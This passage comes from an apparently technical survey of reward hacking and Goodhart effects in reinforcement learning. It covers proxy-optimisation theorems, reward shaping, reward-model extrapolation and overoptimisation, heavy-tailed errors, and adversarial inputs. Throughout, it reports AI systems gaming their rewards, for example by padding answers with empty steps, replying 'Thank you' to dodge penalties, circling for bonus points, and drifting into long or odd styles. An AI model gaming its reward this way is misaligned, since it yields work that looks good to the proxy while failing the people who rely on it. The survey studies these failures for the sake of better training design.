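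The proof does not rely on the proxy being linear. In the recommendation example, a proxy of √revenue + √engagement would lead to exactly the same state. The linear proxy also does not put everything into one attribute there, because the resource limit is curved and the possible states therefore do not form a polytope. The missing features cause the loss in this example, and the proxy's linearity does not add to it.

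Driving an attribute to its minimum may be acceptable if the minimum is not very bad. In Theorem 2, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore identify when an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm. The condition is that for every utility level u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be impossible or undesirable. They prove that this condition holds exactly when, for any u, fully optimising any incomplete, strictly increasing proxy pushes utility to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

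For any utility level u, compactness guarantees a highest proxy score among the possible states worth at least u. From the state with that score, the system can still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a rewarded one. A system that keeps optimising will eventually exceed the highest score among those states, so it must end up in a state worth less than u.

A smaller example shows the importance of the condition. Let utility be a + b, let the resource limit be

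a + eᵃ + b + eᵇ ≤ 2,

and let the proxy reward only a. The best state is a = b = 0. If b can fall to −10, the optimiser reaches a = 2.3 and total utility is −7.7. If b can fall to −100, the optimiser reaches a = 4.6 and total utility is −95.4. Each further unit of a consumes more resources than the one before, so the optimiser sacrifices ever more of b to get it. If the limit were simply a + b ≤ 0, the optimiser could trade b for a at one to one and total utility would stay at zero, even with b missing from the proxy.

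As a remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that designers reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources, and revise the choice as the world changes. In the recommendation example, those are whichever attributes are currently lowest. This approach guarantees improvement only if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designers to keep up. If the system also leaves the unrewarded attributes alone, a suitable sequence of proxies can lead to the best possible state.

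Many AI systems neglect unmeasured qualities without abandoning them completely. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this with an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. The agent's weight on a measured quality is λ times its reward weight plus (1 − λ) times its true weight. Its weight on an unmeasured quality is just (1 − λ) times the true weight. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, represents how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. In the model, λ is estimated by comparing behaviour with and without evaluation.

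In the earlier task, the agent has ten hours and the true value is √a + √b. If only a is measured, its reward weight is correct and λ is 0.8, then the agent's weights are 1 and 0.2. It spends about 9.6 hours on a and 0.4 on b. The result is worth 3.72, compared with 3.16 for neglecting b entirely and 4.47 for the even split. The unmeasured part still gets some time because its first few minutes are extremely productive. Wang and Huang note that without that assumption, the agent may put no effort into some qualities.

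They conclude that underinvestment in unmeasured qualities is inevitable, building on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 work on employees with several tasks. However, they assume that effort on one quality never improves another. If making code pass its tests also makes it easier to read, rewarding passed tests can improve readability even when readability isn't measured.

### Expected reward is always linear in something

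A designer can avoid a reward that is linear in its features, but every standard reinforcement learning problem contains another kind of linearity. Let η(s, a) be the frequency with which a policy takes action a in state s, counting later visits for less if the problem discounts the future. If R(s, a) is the reward for each visit, the expected return is

Σ η(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

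The expected return is a weighted sum of visit frequencies, whether R is a step function or a neural network. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) builds on the fact that the achievable frequencies form a polytope when there are finitely many states and actions. The polytope's corners correspond to deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state.

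At least one deterministic policy is therefore optimal for any reward, but that does not make its behaviour extreme. A deterministic policy is a corner in the space of visit frequencies, which means that it behaves consistently, while extreme behaviour corresponds to a corner in the space of features. If the reward in the toy example were the true quality, the best deterministic policy would always write an answer of length 3.

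The polytope helps explain why the true reward can rise and then fall during training. Karwowski and colleagues draw the proxy and true rewards as arrows, each pointing in the direction that reward rises fastest. If the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees and the policy starts inside the polytope, following the proxy increases both rewards at first. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and move along that face, which may reduce the true reward.

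Suppose two coordinates, x between −1 and 3 and y between −1 and 1, describe how the visit frequencies differ from those of the starting policy. The proxy is x + 2y and the true reward is −x + 2y, so the angle between their arrows is about 53 degrees. Training starts at (0, 0) and follows the proxy's arrow until it reaches the edge at (0.5, 1). It then moves along the edge to the corner at (3, 1).

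| Point | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Edge, (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Final corner, (3, 1) | 5 | −1 |

The proxy also rises more slowly after the turn, by 1 per unit of distance instead of 2.24. Karwowski and colleagues use this slowdown as a signal to stop. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below

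sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow).

With θ = 53 degrees, the threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 = 1.79, so training stops at the edge with a true reward of 1.5. While the gain is above the threshold, continuing cannot lower any reward within the permitted angle, but once the gain is below it, continuing would lower at least one. When each stretch of the path has a lower gain than the last, as here, the stopping point also has the best worst-case reward on the path.

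The guarantee fails if the designer underestimates the angle. With θ = 20 degrees, the threshold in the example would be 0.76, and training would continue to the corner where the true reward is −1. Too much caution also loses reward, since stopping at the edge would give up half of what is available if the proxy were perfect.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas in small simulated environments such as grids and branching trees. They randomly generated pairs of rewards and varied how closely the proxy matched the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That percentage depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for language models. Their stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an estimate of the visit frequencies,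 which is noisy and takes a lot of computation to obtain in large environments.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect again

The return is also a sum over time, so any bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly counts in full each time. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives a well-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the score found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

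Intermediate bonuses like these can speed up learning, as they did for the brick-stacking arm. DeepMind (2020) calls the targets a shaping reward and says the agent circled because they were not potential-based. With potential-based shaping, the agent would lose on one part of the circle what it gained on another, so a full circle would earn nothing.

Developers of coding agents use the same idea. *SWE-MILE* (2026) rewards each step by the current measure of progress minus the previous one. Opening a file for the second time earns nothing, and an agent that breaks working code to fix it loses reward before it gains any. The loss and gain cancel exactly only if they count equally, but *SWE-MILE* also limits large changes in test results asymmetrically.

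A fixed bonus for good habits can still prevent an agent from finishing its work. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that earned one reward for the final result and another for desirable steps, such as inspecting the video. The agents learned to keep gathering evidence until they ran out of turns. With a fixed weight on the second reward, 44.1% of attempts ended this way, compared with 0.3% when only the result counted. The researchers reduced the problem by lowering the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th training updates, so that the bonus guided early learning but could not dominate later.

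### Reasoning steps: the sum or the minimum

Reward models for reasoning often score each step of an answer, and the usual reinforcement learning objective adds up these scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, combined such scores with a reward for correct answers to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model learned to write many short, useless steps, some only a word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than a model trained only on correctness.

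In one answer, the reward model correctly scored the empty step "Step nothing" at 0.13, far below sensible steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored above 0.9. But 0.13 is still positive, so every empty step increased the total, which reached 146.

Adding a constant to every score is harmless when each answer has a single score, but when scores are summed over steps, it changes the value of writing another step. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would have changed the empty step's score from 0.13 to −0.37. One remedy from Gao, Xu and colleagues uses this effect by subtracting a threshold from each score. It then replaces any positive result with zero, so extra steps cannot raise the total. Another of their remedies rewards the difference between adjacent steps' scores, so most of a long sum cancels. Both remedies made training more stable in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

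*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum, so an answer's value is the score of its worst step. If the steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.5, the sum is 1.3 and the minimum is −0.5. Adding another step with a score of 0.9 raises the sum to 2.2 but leaves the minimum unchanged. The minimum also keeps an answer's value within the range of a single step's score, however long the answer becomes.

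They compared the two rules on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Under the sum, training collapsed at step 25. Planning steps had earned higher scores than attempts at a solution, so the model learned to write plans without solving the problem. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. Under the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged between 48 and 49, about the same as a model trained only on whether its final answers were correct.

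This is unusually direct evidence that the form of a reward matters, because both runs used the same model to score steps. Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the model began to give irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or empty ones. The reward model's score for a step did not depend on whether anything followed it, so these harmless openings scored highly, and when the answer ended there, no later step could lower the minimum. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also reports reward hacking before the end of training in some runs that used the minimum.

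Cheng and colleagues had more success when they added correct final answers for a tenth of the training problems. Training stayed stable, and the average benchmark score reached 53.3. Most of the gain in the average came from a single benchmark, so the evidence is stronger for greater stability than for greater ability.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Even a small reward for an intermediate step can replace the final goal if the agent can collect it indefinitely. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) demonstrate this with a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. The agent usually waits in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which has a large reward M and returns the agent to the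 common state.

Let M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on waits an average of 100 steps, loses 1 reward and then gains 100. Its net gain is 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the intermediate state a reward of q instead of −1. Staying there earns q per step, and always moving on earns 0.01 × (100 + q)/1.02. Staying earns more whenever q is greater than 0.99. A proxy reward of 1% of the reward for the goal is therefore enough to make the agent stay in the intermediate state forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

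This is the same sensitivity to weights as in the task with ten hours. The goal is so hard to revisit that even the best policy spends only about 1% of its time there, so a reward of 100 at the goal averages little more per step than a reward of 1 received at every step. A small change in the proxy then moves the optimum from one corner of the visit-frequency polytope to another.

Learned rewards are prone to this mistake because people often prefer things that are useful only as means to an end. Someone who compares two short clips of a game may prefer the one that leaves the player closer to winning, even if neither player has scored. Standard methods treat the preference as reflecting only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that such a method, given unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same state, can learn each state's value (the future reward that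 people expect from it) instead of its immediate reward.

They connect the result to an agent that other researchers trained in 2018 to play the game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to get a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The top rung was a promising position, so the learned reward there was high. The agent could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

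The theorem about severe misalignment applies only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of confusing reward with value is probably too strict for real systems. They expect the problem to arise when a valuable goal is hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. They give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist may keep assigning one-minute exercises, since a cured patient would provide no further reward.

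## Neural reward models outside their training data

A linear reward keeps the same slope everywhere because the designer chose a straight line. A neural network can fit curves in its training data, but when it extrapolates, or scores inputs outside the range of that data, its scores depend on its architecture and training. This matters during optimisation because the optimiser moves the policy towards whichever unfamiliar outputs score highest. A network that underrates unfamiliar outputs does little harm, since the optimiser moves the policy away from them.

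### Networks that continue in a straight line

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z. With one hidden layer of m units, the network's output is

f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_m max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

Each ReLU unit is constant on one side of a threshold and linear on the other. Along any straight line out from the origin, the network's output is therefore linear beyond the last threshold. This argument puts no bound on how far out that threshold is, and it fails for an infinitely wide network, which can have infinitely many thresholds.

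Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for a ReLU network with two layers (one hidden layer and an output layer) and a squared-error loss. They assumed the "neural tangent kernel" regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitesimal steps. Take any direction v from the origin and a starting point tv. As t grows,

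f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β_v h for every h > 0,

where the slope β_v depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the actual slope and β_v shrinks at least as fast as 1/t.

Their experiments with finite networks agree with the theorem. Across different depths, widths and learning rates, the networks' predictions outside the training range were nearly linear (R² above 0.99), often from close to the edge of the data. The networks therefore extrapolated badly when the true function was a quadratic, a cosine or a square root.

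Even when the true function is linear, a neural network extrapolates it reliably only if the training data cover every direction. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or allowed some inputs to take only negative values, the errors outside the data became much larger. A reward model has the same problem if, for example, all the confident answers in its data are also correct. The data then cannot separate the value of confidence from the value of correctness.

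Other activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues tried hyperbolic tangent, cosine and quadratic units, and each extrapolated well only when the true function had a similar shape. With quadratic units, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic correctly but a four-layer network did not, because extra layers produce higher powers of the input. In the toy example, a two-layer network with quadratic units always computes a parabola in x. An exact fit to the three training points would therefore recover the true quality, but the designer would have to know in advance that a parabola was the right shape.

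### Networks that level off or return to an average

Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size, changes this behaviour. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that, for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, one normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output within a fixed limit for every input. Without one, some training datasets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In tests on one-dimensional curves, ordinary ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while normalised networks soon levelled off. The guarantee depends on how the network learns, because other weights can fit the same data perfectly and still give unlimited outputs.

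Inputs with many dimensions often produce a third pattern. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets with different kinds of unfamiliar input. The further the inputs were from the training data, the closer the predictions came to a constant, roughly the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input. Kang and colleagues traced this to weaker signals in the networks' later layers, which let the fixed bias terms dominate the output. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has searched for deliberately.

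None of these results shows how a transformer reward model scores unfamiliar text. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover such a model, which starts from pretrained weights and uses attention and normalisation layers. The model's input is a sequence of tokens, so there is no obvious way to move ten times further in the same direction. Kang and colleagues' constant is also hard to define for a model trained on comparisons, because a model that gives every response the same score fits such data equally well whatever that score is.

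Most transformer language models have a normalisation layer just before the output. A linear head applied to that layer's output has a maximum possible score, because the normalised values are limited in size. A bad answer can still outscore a good one within that limit.

### The network in the toy example

The training points in the toy example are (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 8). A piecewise-linear network can pass through all three, with a slope of 5 between the first two and 3 between the last two. If it keeps the last slope, its score beyond x = 2 is 8 + 3(x − 2). The optimiser then chooses x = 10, where the proxy reward is 32 and the true quality is −40. (A real network could bend again between or beyond the points, so its final slope might not be exactly 3.)

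The table compares this network with two others that fit the data equally well. The second starts with the same slope at x = 2 but levels off towards 12, following 12 − 4e^(−0.75(x − 2)). The third starts falling back to the average training score, 4.33, as soon as it leaves the data.

| Behaviour beyond x = 2 | Length chosen | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues with slope 3 | 10 | 32 | −40 |
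| Levels off below 12 | 10 | 12.0 | −40 |
| Returns to the average | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The second network's score has a limit but still rises all the way to x = 10, so the limit does not help by itself. It helps when combined with a penalty on length. With a penalty of 1 per unit, the optimiser stops at about 3.5 under the second network, where true quality is 8.8, but still goes to 10 under the first. Returning to an average is the safest of the three here, though it prevents the optimiser from finding the best length, 3.

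More data would also help the first network. If the designer measured quality at x = 3 and x = 4 as well, the results would be 9 and 8, and the network's last slope would be −1. The optimiser would then choose x = 3, the best length. The network would still give x = 10 a score of 2 instead of −40, but that error would no longer affect the optimiser's choice.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-known measurements of what happens as a language model policy moves outside the reward model's training data come from Gao and colleagues, who used a gold reward model. They optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against proxy reward models of different sizes, using best-of-n and PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty, so the policy could move further from its starting point without being penalised.

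They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Broadly, α sets the early improvement and β the later decline. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and falls to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

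"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its formulas by trying several rather than deriving them from theory. However, it settled on the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Larger proxies gave better results. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy, and β fell as the proxy grew. More training data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

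Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. Their larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

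Results vary a lot between prompts, which the averages don't show. In one example, the prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, and a proxy with 12 million parameters picked the answers.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
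| 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer scored highest at n = 10, but worse answers scored higher at larger n. The gold model also wrongly scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold score in these experiments is an imperfect measure of what people would want.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to extrapolation, because independent, normally distributed errors would not make the score fall. Their experiments did not isolate this cause.

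### What later work changed

Later studies found the same pattern with other training methods. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues observed a similar decline in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The decline also appears with rubrics, so it does not require a smooth neural score. In one of *Rubric Dropout*'s medical runs, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

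Collecting new human judgements during training should help, because the reward model then learns about the outputs the policy now produces. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances from each round can be added together, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that k rounds of retraining add βd log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would add as much as going from two to four. The survey cites a study by Wolf and colleagues that also found diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

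Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write their judgements as text, suggests otherwise. Models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed tests but were usually worse as rewards during training, and partly trained reward models sometimes gave better results than fully trained ones. The study also confirms that larger reward models work better, a benefit that continued even when the reward model was larger than the policy.

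The formula from Aouad and colleagues, in which the achievable gain depends on the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons, adds a rule for when to stop. They model the gold rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K). The data set another limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest. If each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, the gain is at most

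σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

They therefore recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). With p = 1, the budget is 6.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 13.8 for a million. A larger budget risks over-optimisation, while a smaller one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused.

The rewards in this model are independent, so the reward for one response provides no information about the reward for a similar one, and the theory does not cover extrapolation. It also does not predict a decline in the gold score, because a suitable proxy and dataset can preserve a gain close to the limit at any budget. A shortage of data can therefore explain why improvement stops, but cannot by itself explain a decline.

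### How many turning points?

Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem about best-of-n and similar ways of selecting among sampled outputs. If stronger selection shifts probability steadily towards higher proxy scores, then the average of any bounded true reward has at most one turning point as selection strengthens. So if the average true reward rises and then falls, its first peak is also its highest. Best-of-n meets the condition because the ratio of the densities for n₂ and n₁ draws at proxy quantile u is (n₂/n₁)u^(n₂ − n₁), which rises with u when n₂ is greater than n₁.

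That condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy score and above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Its average under best-of-n is

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 0.40 for a single draw, 0.61 for n = 3, 0.05 for n = 45 and 0.63 for n = 1,000. The true reward rises, falls and rises again. The published proof relies on a theorem about sign changes that applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with n.

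The result does hold for best-of-n if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy quantile rises. Let r(u) be the true reward at quantile u and suppose it is smooth, rising up to u = c and falling afterwards. The slope of the average true reward with respect to n, divided by cⁿ, is

∫ r′(u) (u/c)ⁿ (−log u) du, from u = 0 to 1.

Below c, r′ is positive and (u/c)ⁿ shrinks as n grows. Above c, r′ is negative and (u/c)ⁿ grows. The positive part of the total therefore shrinks and the negative part grows, so the total can change sign only once. If the true reward falls and then rises, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

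This condition is plausible for a proxy that is reliable up to some score and unreliable above it. Khalaf and colleagues built such a proxy by reversing the relationship between proxy and true reward for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. At about n = 50, best-of-n picks from the reversed group 92% of the time. At this n and above, their tuned version of soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. The tuning requires true-reward scores for a sample of responses. With enough of these scores, a designer can also check a wide range of n for a second peak.

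### Light and heavy tails

The effect of a KL penalty depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) expresses the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward, or "utility", and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0 as x grows. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails, and power laws have heavy ones.

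If the error is independent of the true reward and both have light tails, a KL penalty works well. The KL optimum multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The average true reward is therefore the same as if the designer had used V as the reward, although the policy moves further from its starting point. As β falls towards zero, the average true reward keeps rising, and it rises without limit if V is unbounded.

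Heavy tails break this argument, because the average of e^(U/β) becomes infinite. Kwa and colleagues show how a policy can then earn a huge proxy reward while barely changing. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose a target c for the average proxy reward and a much larger threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, keeping their relative proportions the same.
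3. Scale down the probabilities of all other outputs so that the total is 1.
4. Let t grow. The outputs above t contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average proxy reward, while the KL divergence falls towards zero.

The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(U > t)),

where P refers to the starting policy. With a heavy tail, −log P(U > t) grows more slowly than t, so dividing by t drives the expression to zero. The table gives the full KL divergence for c = 10 with two starting distributions. In the first, the probability of scoring above t is t⁻³ for t ≥ 1, and in the second it is e^(−t).

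| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL divergence, power-law tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 9.99 |

As a policy favours ever rarer and more extreme outputs, its KL divergence stays close to 10 with the exponential tail but falls almost to zero with the power-law tail. In the power-law case, the target c can be arbitrarily large, so the proxy reward has no limit. If the true reward has a light tail, its average cannot rise noticeably at such a small KL divergence, so the policy is no more useful than the one it started from.

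Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist but do not show that training will find them. A policy-gradient method would first have to sample some of the rare outputs. If it did, a KL penalty would do little to stop it from exploiting them.

A network that extrapolates linearly passes a heavy tail in one of its inputs on to its score, while a network with a bounded output does not. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so its scores cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but they could still follow a power law over the range that an optimiser can reach.

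Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two public reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores for random token sequences were approximately normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores for 30,000 random sequences was harder to classify, but random sequences are less relevant to training than model-written texts.

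They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model, but its average reward would be only about 0.02 higher. So neither model offers the low-KL gamble in the table, at least with the sequences this search found. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking a reward model's calibration in the tail before using it for best-of-n. This check requires an independent source of true scores.

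Light tails do not explain away the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in real reward models the error depends on the true reward, so that outputs with large errors also tend to be worse. They give an example in which dependence alone limits improvement. Let V have a standard normal distribution, and let the error have a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and be zero otherwise. The highest scores then nearly all go to middling outputs with lucky errors. As selection becomes stronger, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling outputs, those with V close to 1 need the least luck.)

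### Drifts in style

Length is the most familiar example of this drift. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that longer answers may really be better within the training data but stop being better beyond it, as in the toy example. Alternatively, informative answers may tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length even though adding words never improved an answer. More comparisons between very long answers would help with the first problem, while the second requires comparisons between answers that differ in length but are equally informative.

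Length often grows with other signs of effort. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model trained with GRPO whose answers became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and more legal jargon. On 320 held-out examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. On a separate set of 84 examples, accuracy fell early in training, from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. Reward models can also favour narrower features. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports one that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

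OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of an odd habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, when OpenAI noticed that the words were concentrated in responses from an optional "Nerdy" personality. Those were 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, a rate per response about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

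OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Differences between tasks can't explain this preference, but other differences between the outputs, such as a more playful tone, could.

The habit also spread beyond the prompts where it was rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reused some of the model's outputs as examples for later training, and suggests that this feedback loop made the problem worse. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

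The account shows that a small preference can affect responses to prompts far from those where the designer applied it. A single mention of a goblin was harmless, and OpenAI noticed the pattern only once it was common. The account does not describe the functional form of the Nerdy reward, so it is not evidence that a smooth score caused the drift. A pass/fail judge of playfulness could have favoured the same words.

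OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the creatures and filtered mentions of them out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to stop it from mentioning goblins.

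## Adversarial inputs to neural reward models

An adversarial input scores very high although people can see that it is bad, and it turns up only through search. Ordinary extrapolation errors are far easier to find. When a reward model overrates length, almost any long answer scores too high, so the policy finds the exploit by drifting toward longer answers. An adversarial input lies in such a small region that random inputs almost always miss it, and an optimiser reaches it by following differences in score. Researchers first studied such inputs in image classifiers, where changes too small for people to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident mistake.

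### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that these mistakes arise because neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The score rises most if every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the average size of a weight is m, the total increase is

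ε × m × n.

With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.1 to each input, each change shifts the output by about 0.001. When every change has the same sign as its weight, these shifts add up to 10. If the signs are random and the weights are all the same size, most of the shifts cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Random changes miss the total of 10 because it is 100 standard deviations out, but a search that uses the gradient finds it in one step.

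Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. The same one-step method also fooled deep networks.

Text doesn't allow this directly, because words can't be changed by small amounts. But the last layer of a typical reward model is linear in thousands of internal values, so wording that shifts many of them slightly in the right direction would have the same effect.

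### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score of the unaltered image grows with the number of inputs, as does the change in score that an attack causes, so the ratio of the change to the score stays constant. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, the changes needed to fool a linear classifier were no harder to see. This objection depends on the extra inputs repeating the same signal. If a model gave weight to unrelated inputs that averaged zero, their contribution to the unaltered score would grow only with the square root of their number, and the ratio would rise.

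Tanay and Griffin also built a linear classifier that has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half, so its output changes only when the right half changes colour, which people can see. They proposed that adversarial examples arise when the boundary between classes tilts along a direction in which the training images barely vary. The tilt barely reduces accuracy, but it brings the boundary close to every image. A reward model could have the same fault if its training answers hardly differed in some feature, since almost any weight on that feature would fit the comparisons.

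Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested whether deep networks are nearly linear around an image. They divided the line from an image to its adversarial version into the pieces on which the network is exactly linear. In ordinary networks on one dataset, the adversarial direction typically crossed 36% more pieces per unit of distance than a random direction. The slope at the original image poorly predicted the slopes along the line, with an average error above 250%. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces, so greater linearity went with greater robustness.

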